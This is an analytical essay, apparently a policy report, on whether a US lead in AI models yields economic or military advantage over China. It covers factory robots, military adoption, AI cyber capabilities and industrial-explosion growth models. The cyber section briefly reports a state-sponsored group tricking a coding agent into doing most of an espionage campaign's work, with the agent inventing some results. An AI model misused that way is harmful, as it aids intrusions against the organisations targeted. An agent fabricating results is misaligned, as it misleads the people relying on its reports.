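Robot counts measure automation, and only part of that is AI. Most industrial robots do a narrow task, and a welding arm that repeats one programmed movement counts as much as one controlled by an AI model. Robots are also concentrated in a few industries. According to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), makers of electronics, cars, and metal goods and machinery installed 72% of China's new robots in 2025. Under Ding's theory, spreading robots to other industries would matter more for China than dominating the robot business. One sign of that spread is that installations in the food and drink industry grew by 86% in 2024, though from a low base, according to Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*.

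China still buys many of its robots from foreign companies. Chinese makers' share of the home market rose from about a quarter to 57% in a decade, but slipped to 55% in 2025 as foreign suppliers' sales grew faster. In the car industry, which has long used robots, Chinese makers supplied only 31% of robots in 2024, and their established competitors are mostly Japanese and European. Washington would therefore need its allies' help to use this dependence against China, and would have less leverage than it does with chips. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States, because China has so many suppliers of motors, sensors and batteries.

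### Humanoid robots

Companies sold about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, most of them Chinese. Unitree alone reported shipping more than 5,500. These figures may overstate demand from ordinary businesses. China Mobile, a state-controlled phone company and an investor in Unitree, bought $17 million worth of humanoids from Unitree and other Chinese makers that year. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that start-ups have reason to exaggerate their orders, and that buyers have reason to exaggerate their purchases to collect subsidies.

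Humanoids need a person to steer them remotely for many of the tasks they perform in demonstrations. They can handle objects, but the software that would let them work alone is less advanced than the hardware. Factory owners may also prefer cheaper, simpler machines. State customers can keep the makers in business while they work on these problems, but the main test will be whether private factories buy more humanoids without subsidies.

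### American strengths and weak Chinese demand

American companies have far more money to put into AI. By Luong's figures, the four largest American cloud companies invested about nine times as much in AI in 2025 as their main Chinese counterparts. But a higher estimate of $98 billion for China would make the ratio less than four to one. American customers are also more used to paying for software.

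A larger share of Americans than of Chinese people use AI, according to a Microsoft estimate that Luong cites, though its data on China are less reliable. With four times the population, China would still have more than twice as many users. But the estimate doesn't measure how much each person uses AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for recipes counts the same as an engineer who uses AI all day. Luong found no standard measure of how much businesses in either country use AI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), also thinks China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many people assume.

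Governments in China have found it easier to pay for computing equipment than to get businesses to use it. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, but data centres there were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity in 2025. These figures don't prove that Chinese companies have little use for AI, because some of that capacity may be in the wrong place or have unsuitable chips.

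Cheung finds three obstacles to using robots in American factories: the robots remain expensive, manufacturers don't want to reorganise their plants around immature machines, and start-ups can't gather enough data without long-term customers. American factory owners faced much the same problem when they installed electric motors.

### Whether robots need frontier models

A robot has to react many times a second, which is easier with a small model than a large one. Suppose a robot's onboard chip can read 200 GB a second from memory. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 GB, so the chip can run it about 67 times a second. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at each step. The same chip could run it only about six times a second, and the robot would need about 1,000 GB of memory to hold the whole model.

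Chinese researchers already work with smaller models. Shanghai AI Lab built InternVLA-M1, a robot-control model, from a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Researchers at Nvidia have argued that small models can do most of the routine steps in AI agents' work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost, leaving occasional hard problems to large ones. In a factory, a large model in a data centre could similarly break a job into steps for small models on the robots to carry out.

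Models a few months behind the best are probably good enough for most factory work. If a company needs three years to plan and build a production line, using a model that is seven months old hardly changes when the line opens or what it can do. The company can also update the software later.

Robots that can do almost any physical job are a harder case, because nobody has the software for them yet. Developers need to train it on recordings of robots moving and handling things, rather than text from the internet, and China has more robots at work to make these recordings. The United States may be able to replace some of them by using its chips to generate artificial scenes for robots to practise on. Nvidia trained Cosmos, a model that generates videos of the physical world, on 9,000 trillion tokens, 250 times as much data as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Luong doubts that artificial data can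 replace real recordings.

### Testing Kahl's forecast

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl forecasts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies keep their lead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly weaker technology around the world and build AI into machines, factories and infrastructure.

Much of the evidence fits this outcome. In December 2025 ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek's had 451 million, while China was installing nine times as many factory robots as the United States. Chinese models also lead in downloads abroad. Kahl thought that American sales of H200 chips would make this outcome more likely, but Nvidia sold few of them in China before it stopped shipping them. Chinese factories set their 2025 robot record before those sales began, so China's lead in factory automation doesn't depend on the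 sales.

The division is less clear in the software that controls machines. Chan reports that many people regard the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders in driverless technology, and that Google DeepMind and the start-up Physical Intelligence make some of the best general models for robots. China's clearest physical advantages are that it makes machines cheaply and has many places to use them. Kahl's forecast would be wrong if American robot software became so good that factories everywhere had to buy it, or if data from Chinese factories produced the best robot models and China then took the lead in software too.

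Countries that lead in different parts of AI also may not gain equally from it. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's. If AI raised the value that factories add by 10% and changed nothing else, China's economy would grow by 2.5% and America's by 1%. If it instead raised the value added by the rest of the economy by 10%, China's economy would grow by 7.5% and America's by 9%. China therefore has more to gain from AI in factories than the United States does, but both countries would gain more from AI that transforms office work and other services, where large models and plenty of compute help most.

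### Productivity gains so far

Researchers and companies have measured gains only in individual workplaces. Changan's highly automated car factory in Chongqing has more than 2,000 robots and self-driving vehicles, completes a car every minute and reportedly makes cars for 20% less than traditional methods would. Much of that saving probably comes from ordinary automation, and the factory is a showpiece. The Guangdong factory is a more direct example of AI at work, but its savings are small. In an economy of roughly $20 trillion, about 140,000 factories would each have to save $140,000 a year for the total to reach 0.1% of output.

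The best evidence comes from software, and that evidence has changed quickly. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may therefore be unreliable. In 2026, METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but this estimate is less rigorous than the trial, and few companies know as much about AI as Anthropic does.

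None of this shows that AI has raised productivity across either economy, or that one country is gaining more than the other. If Ding is right about the timing, no large gain will appear in the national figures before 2030. A large gain before then, especially in offices, would support the view that AI can speed up its own adoption, and it would make the American lead in compute more valuable.

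## How a lead in models becomes military advantage

Armed forces, much like factories, adopt AI by connecting a model to older systems and then reorganising their work around it. They also have to keep its use secret, and its mistakes can kill people. A better model strengthens armed forces only after they get access to it, link it to classified networks and data, test it and train units to fight with it. If the model directs weapons, they also need enough of those weapons.

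### From a released model to a working force

A country's armed forces don't automatically get its best models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Anthropic insisted on limits to the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and on May 1, 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose frontier models may run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. China's military also buys commercial models, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

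Getting a model onto a military network takes much longer than signing a contract. In the United States, security authorisation for one system can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting it in under six. Accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing centre takes 6 to 18 months, and can take more than two years if the centre is classified or complex. The country's large stock of chips therefore does little for a unit whose classified network has few of them. Contractors also often keep the rights to data from the military's own operations, so the Pentagon can't use it to train models.

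The Pentagon has less capacity to test models than it had two years ago. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the cuts will eventually slow adoption, because soldiers avoid systems they don't trust. Too much trust is also dangerous. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews relying on a largely automatic mode shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for more testing; Chaudhry works on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute. The Carnegie Endowment wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing instead of making deep cuts to it, and to put technically skilled people in fighting units as well as at headquarters.

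### Weeks or years

Anthropic claims that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can deploy that ability "in weeks, not years". The company uses this claim to argue for tighter controls on China. The Pentagon has a similar goal, and its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release.

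The American campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, gives the claim some support. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. Once a military has a platform like this, it can probably replace the model inside it within weeks. But the platform itself took years to develop after the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017.

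Adoption elsewhere has been uneven. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that adoption was still under 50%. A rise of 1,775% is almost 19-fold, so use must have started very low.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, offered a general explanation in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much a military has to reorganise to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but its navy used them mainly to support battleships. The American and Japanese navies reorganised their fleets around carriers and overtook it. Horowitz returned to the problem of slow adoption in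 2025, as a co-author of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*

On this theory, AI models should spread easily among militaries, because commercial companies have already paid to develop them, but new ways of fighting that depend on the models should spread slowly. This could hurt the United States if its armed forces resist change. It could help if they reorganise successfully, because China would find the new organisation much harder to copy than the model.

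Slow adoption doesn't remove a lead if both sides are equally slow. The lead in the field is

F = L + R − O

where L is the lead in models, R is the time the rival takes to field a model and O is the leader's own time. Suppose American models are six months ahead. If both militaries take 15 months to field one, the American lead in the field is still six months. If China's takes nine months and America's takes 15, the lead is zero. Outsiders know much less about delays in the Chinese military than about those in the Pentagon, so they can't say which example is closer to the truth.

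### Cyber operations and the Mythos case

A new model can be used sooner in cyber operations than in other military work, because it does the work itself and needs no factory or new weapon. A few months of exclusive access can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. For this purpose, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software in early April 2026, in an effort it called Project Glasswing.

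Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those categories. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look powerful, but outside evidence also shows a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May.

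Repairs were much slower. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Some of the other reports were only days old, but several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

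Other models caught up with Mythos at different speeds, with Chinese models taking longer than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By April 30, Britain's AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and anyone could already use GPT-5.5 (Willison, 2026). AISI had compared it with an early version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tested a later version, which took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5.

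| Model | Available from | Comparison with Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (American) | April 2026 | level with an early version, behind the later one |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | July 2026 | far behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | about September 2026 | similarly strong at building exploits, according to Anthropic |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | October 2026, weights in November | level with Mythos 5, the June successor |

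The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi completed the attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and the networks had no active defenders. Neither model could break into AISI's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models had already done so.

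Defenders therefore had five to seven months before anyone could download a model with comparable abilities. In July, CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, and AISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi did not exploit any of them to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature in arguing in June that restricting Mythos was already pointless.

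A short lead can have lasting effects, because flaws that defenders repair during it stay repaired after rivals catch up. But publishing a repair can also help attackers. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An intruder who gets into a network during a short lead may also stay there after rivals catch up. Anthropic argues that if China had been first to build a model capable of such intrusions, it could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure.

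A rival can also use the leader's models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's results because it invented some of them.

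Model quality is the main limit on building an attack. Epoch puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend on this skill, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The amount of inference matters more in finding flaws, because defenders can search many programs at once. Epoch could not tell how much of the rise in discoveries came from a better model and how much from extra spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

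Running a model against a single target is cheap. AISI paid about $85 for a long attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated $46 for the Chinese GLM-5.2. China has enough chips for many thousands of such attempts. America's larger stock of compute helps more with checking all the software a country depends on, but the number of people who can repair the flaws then limits how many get fixed.

### Intelligence and planning

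Militaries collect far more images, intercepted messages and sensor data than people can read. A model that sorts this material has to run all the time, so the amount of inference a military can run limits how much of the material it can use. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that when rivals can all use the same ideas in AI, they compete instead on infrastructure, people and speed of adoption. CNAS (2026) likewise expects any lab's lead in model performance to be short-lived, and computing infrastructure to matter at least as much as that lead.

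America's national lead in compute gives it less of a military advantage than one might expect, because a government can give its military priority access to scarce chips. If Chinese companies own about 1 million H100-equivalents, 5% of them would be 50,000, more than Meituan used to train LongCat 2.0. Those chips could support a great deal of intelligence work, though other Chinese users would have to do without them. The United States could use far more chips for this work, but only if it installed them on secure networks.

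A lead in model quality is also hard to protect. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that rivals can copy abilities from the public models that the Pentagon's systems depend on. They can't copy the Pentagon's satellites or secret data this way.

AI can already suggest targets faster than the United States has been able to strike them. Kane and Chaudhry report that American forces made 13,000 strikes in the 38 days of Epic Fury, or about 340 a day. Project Maven says it has since raised the targeting rate to 5,000 in a day, almost 15 times as many. The number of aircraft and munitions, the supply of worthwhile targets and the time needed to check them must have limited the campaign more than the model's speed did.

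Checking is the hardest of these to speed up. American doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, the military would need about 167 reviewers working at once if each decision took ten minutes to review, or six if each took 20 seconds. Israeli reviewers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had flagged in Gaza, although the Israeli military disputes parts of that account.

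Model quality still matters because a more accurate model would need less checking. In a 2024 evaluation by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the AI system Maven identified 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven has probably improved since then, but the Pentagon has published no newer comparison.

### Autonomous weapons and production in a long war

In autonomous weapons, the number of machines is usually the limit. A small drone can't carry a frontier model, and it doesn't need one to recognise a vehicle or follow a route. Better software still helps, for instance by letting a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut its radio link. If N is the number of drones and p the chance that each one hits its target, the expected number of hits is

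H = N × p

Suppose one side has 50,000 drones that hit 80% of the time, and the other has 4 million that hit 10% of the time. The first side gets 40,000 hits and the second gets 400,000. Even perfect software would give the first side only 50,000 hits.

The hit rates are invented, but the numbers of drones are real. Ukraine makes about 4 million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring about 50,000. The two figures cover different kinds of drone, and many of Ukraine's are small and short-range. But cheap drones need no special technology, so the American shortage comes mainly from the way the Pentagon buys weapons. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) also calls the American problem institutional, not technological. Ruzic argues, partly from data on strikes by Russia's Lancet drones, that scarcity pushes America's adversaries to make choices that are more lethal than what well-funded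 Western procurement produces.

Production matters more the longer a war lasts. A country that starts with S weapons and makes m a month can use up to S + m × t in t months. Suppose one country has 100,000 missiles and makes 5,000 a month, while its enemy has 20,000 and makes 20,000 a month. The first country's total supply is larger for a little over five months, and then its enemy's is. A better model might help the first country win before then, but if it doesn't, production will matter more than software. At the pace of Epic Fury, which saw 13,000 strikes in 38 days, a year of war would involve about 125,000 strikes.

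China's large share of world manufacturing would be a great advantage in such a war. The gap is widest in shipbuilding. A US naval intelligence estimate that became public in 2023 put Chinese shipyard capacity at more than 200 times American capacity. Most of that capacity is used for merchant ships, which require different skills and equipment from warships. South Korea and Japan, both American allies, are also large shipbuilders. Still, China could replace lost ships much faster than the United States could, and a lead in AI chips would do little to change that within a few years.

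### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between its first test in July 1945 and the first Soviet test in August 1949. The bombs helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in the same week contributed. After the war, the monopoly let the United States send most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe. It may also have made Stalin more cautious. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin during the blockade of 1948 and 1949.

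But the American nuclear monopoly did not get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe, prevent a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or save the Nationalist side in China's civil war. Moscow also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control.

One reason was that the United States had few bombs and few ways to deliver them. It had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, when only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

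The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. American intelligence had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. Soviet spies had obtained an American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

Today's lead in AI models is weaker than that monopoly in important ways. The Soviet Union had no bomb for four years, while China has its own nuclear weapons and models that are roughly three to seven months behind. A model is also much easier to copy than a bomb, which needs scarce uranium or plutonium. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, and concludes that such leads are too brief to provide lasting security. However, that gap is in test scores, and the Mythos case shows that defenders can achieve something in a few months.

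A lead in AI may be easier to use than a lead in nuclear weapons. After 1945 the United States could threaten to use its bombs, but carrying out the threat would have meant a world war. A government can use better models every day for espionage, cyber defence and planning without starting a world war. Unlike a bomb, AI can also help design its successor, and it already speeds up AI research.

AI would matter far more if it could undermine nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses fears that a far more capable AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through. The AI's owner would then have something close to a new nuclear monopoly, this time with thousands of warheads instead of 50. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the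 paper cites, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if the attacker had superintelligence.

Governments might act on the fear without knowing whether it is justified. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two countries could enter a crisis each believing it would win. A government that thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might also be quicker to fire them.

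## Whether faster growth would make a lead permanent

When an economy takes decades to double, a few months' head start on a rival makes little difference to a country's industrial strength. Some researchers think AI could cut the doubling time to a year or less. A country that started slightly earlier might then end up with several times its rival's factories, robots and weapons.

### Why output might double every year

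The argument begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, which could then build more robots and the factories and power plants they need. Today, extra machines are of little use without extra workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could put far more of its output into growth, resulting in what Binder calls an industrial explosion.

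Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with tables of the machines and buildings each industry holds. From these, Binder estimated that the whole system could double about once a year without human labour.

The estimate assumes that AI and robots can do every job in this industrial economy, that factories keep using 2017 methods, and that the economy switches to machinery, metals and energy and reinvests everything it makes. It depends much less on the price of robots. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock saves about $5,000 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as Binder expects, growth would slow only a little.

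Other assumptions matter more. The last row of this table comes from *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, which belongs to a technical series behind the article.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Binder's main estimate | about 1 year |
| Half of output goes to consumption | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Factories adapt existing and older methods to cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

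The last case is faster because modern factories use expensive machines to save on wages. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less equipment, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap.

None of these rates would apply at first, because the American economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

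In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they would need roughly two years to reproduce that capital. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could halve that time. They credit Binder with suggesting this method, so their agreement with Binder's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. Elsewhere in the note, they put the first doubling at "a few years".

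They also expect a large gain before robots take over manual work. AI could coach manual workers through cameras and headsets, reorganise their companies, and free office workers to do manual work too. Together, these changes might raise physical output about tenfold. In the very long run, they think doubling times could fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies and rats reproduce that fast. These examples show that such speeds are physically possible, but they are weak evidence of when an industrial economy could reach them.

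Most economists don't expect growth this fast. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the disagreement is about whether AI will automate everything, since forecasts of slow growth assume that it won't. Trammell and Korinek's review of the economics of full automation supports this reading. It finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, an older report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, where Binder works), was more cautious, calling explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. It counted the lack of any precedent for growth of 30% a year as evidence against explosive growth, and doubling every year means growth of 100%.

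### What a head start is worth

If output doubles every d years and one country starts L years before its rival, then by the time the rival starts, the leader has multiplied its output by

2^(L/d)

The table applies this to a lead of six months.

| Doubling time | Leader's growth before the rival starts | Leader's size compared with a rival that began twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.09 times | 0.55 |
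| 1 year | 1.41 times | 0.71 |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1 |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2 |

A six-month lead is too short to overtake a rival with twice the industrial base if the leader's base doubles every year. If it doubles every three months, the leader ends up twice as large as that rival.

China's manufacturing sector is about 1.76 times as large as America's, so the United States would need 0.82 doublings of output to match it, which would take about ten months at one doubling a year. The United States currently leads in AI models by three to seven months. For that to be enough time, output would have to double every four to nine months, and the lead in models would have to produce an equally long lead in automated factories.

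In Binder's example, a two-year head start gives four times the production and, in a war, a similar advantage in weapons. No measurement of today's models shows a lead that long.

Once both countries are growing at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stops changing. If the leader is 1.41 times as large when its rival starts, it will still be 1.41 times as large after ten more doublings. The leader can lose that advantage by consuming more of its output instead of reinvesting it. Suppose it starts six months early but reinvests only half its output, and so doubles every 20 months. A rival that reinvested everything and doubled every 12 months would catch up nine months after it started.

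### When growth speeds up

A lead widens by itself only if growth accelerates. A simple formula for this is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output, t is time, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If b is zero, every economy grows at the rate a, whatever its size. If b is above zero, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms, so it pulls further ahead.

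Growth might accelerate because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. That means b in the formula is between 0.2 and 1, and three doublings would make it one-third.

The next table uses that value. Two countries start at the same size, the first doubling takes a year, and one country starts six months before the other.

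| Time since the leader started | Leader's relative size, steady growth | Leader's relative size, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 years | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 years | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 4½ years | 1.4 | about 15 |

The leader stays six months ahead throughout. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage) compares this to two identical cars accelerating on a motorway ramp. If one enters three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between them grows.

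The formula gives infinite output after a little under five years, so it must fail before then. Energy, materials or the limits of technology would eventually slow the leader, and the follower could then catch up. Accelerating growth could therefore produce an enormous but temporary lead.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In a tentative essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. He gives two arguments that it could, one based on accelerating growth and the other on unclaimed resources.

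Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, so the larger one is about 14 years ahead. Suppose both later speed up along the same path until they double every two years. If the smaller one is still 14 years behind, the gap would be seven doublings. The larger economy would then be 128 times the size of the other and produce over 99% of their combined output.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading freely with the rest, the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during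 the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from about 1% of world output and took centuries. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate ASML's lithography machines and much else. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, a delay that a government might accept in return for permanent dominance.

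Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The leader could outgrow everyone else only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading, and its companies would have strong reasons not to cooperate. American AI could make a German factory far more productive, and several American companies would compete to sell it. The factory's new robots would be in Germany, where its owners could study them and the government could tax the profits.

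According to Forethought's essay, the most likely way to meet this condition is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls into a wider effort to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had used AI to seize power might also try to outgrow its rivals. The US government is not making such an effort, since it restricts some AI exports while promoting others.

The argument from unclaimed resources mostly concerns space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would dwarf every other economy. If countries took space resources in proportion to their economies, nobody's share would change. But a country that had temporarily reached 90% of world output could make that share permanent by claiming resources in space, because its share would no longer depend on being ahead in technology. Davidson leaves open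 whether a country with 60% of world output could take almost all of these resources. The argument depends on technology that nobody has yet, and it applies only to a lead that something else has already made very large.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. If it bought $1 trillion of factories and robots that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere. Davidson thinks this is unlikely because capital would have to reproduce about twelve times as fast as Binder expects, and because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

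### How fast a rival could copy

The usual reply to the objection about imitation is that people copy at human speed, however fast AI invents. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that leaks and spying would hardly speed up even if technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Even with the help of spies, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb. At such speeds, a lead of four months to three years would be worth about 30 years of industrial-age progress. Kokotajlo thought that, several times in the past, one country could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.

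The later review retracts a central part of this argument. Kokotajlo had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. If 90% of its new ideas come from public sources, its rivals advance on those ideas too, and the lead in time shrinks greatly. This correction is important because AI methods spread easily between companies.

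AI could also speed up copying. Suppose human engineers need two years to take apart a new machine, understand it and build their own. If the leader's economy doubles every three months, it grows 256-fold in that time. If the rival has AI that can do the same work ten times as fast, copying takes 2.4 months and the leader's economy grows only 1.7-fold. So a rival might keep up if it had good AI of its own, but would have little chance otherwise. China's models are close enough to the frontier to suggest that it would have good enough AI, unless progress became so fast that being a few months behind meant having much weaker AI.

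### The leader in AI or the country with the factories

An existing industrial base helps most with whatever takes longest to build. In the American economy, that is energy production, which *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. China generates about 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States. On Binder's timetable of four years for the first doubling and two for the second, a fully automated America would need about four and a half years to generate as much as China does now.

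A shortage of machine tools would be easier to fix. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the transition industry by industry and finds that American output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the country makes far less of them than rapid growth would require. China's lead in these industries might therefore fade sooner than its lead in electricity.

China might also grow faster from the same starting point. In a discussion of part 1, Binder guessed that it would, because its industry uses more labour and less machinery per unit of output, but could not find reliable data. China already invests a larger share of its output than the United States does.

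Accelerating growth would add to the advantage of size. In the example above, an economy takes a year to double for the first time, so a rival that starts twice as large is a year further along the same growth path. If the rival gets AGI six months later, it is still six months ahead, and its lead then widens. By the same reasoning, China's larger manufacturing sector would make up for a delay of about ten months.

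This holds only if China has enough chips to run its robots. The series estimates that a server with eight H100s could do the thinking for about 130 workers, or 16 per chip. If China has 10% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, its chips could replace about 33 million workers, or a quarter of its manufacturing workforce, so it would be short of chips. The 72% in the United States could replace more than 230 million workers, more people than work there, so the shortages there would be of robots, factories and power.

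Plausible estimates of the computing power a worker's brain needs span four orders of magnitude, so chips might be no obstacle or an overwhelming one. If chips are a major obstacle, the export controls would be much more valuable in an industrial explosion than they are now. If they are not, and the doubling time is near a year, a lead of a few months in AI would help the United States less than China's factories and power plants would help China. The United States could narrow the difference by working with Japan, South Korea and Germany, but it would then share the resulting advantage with them.

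### Whether institutions set the pace

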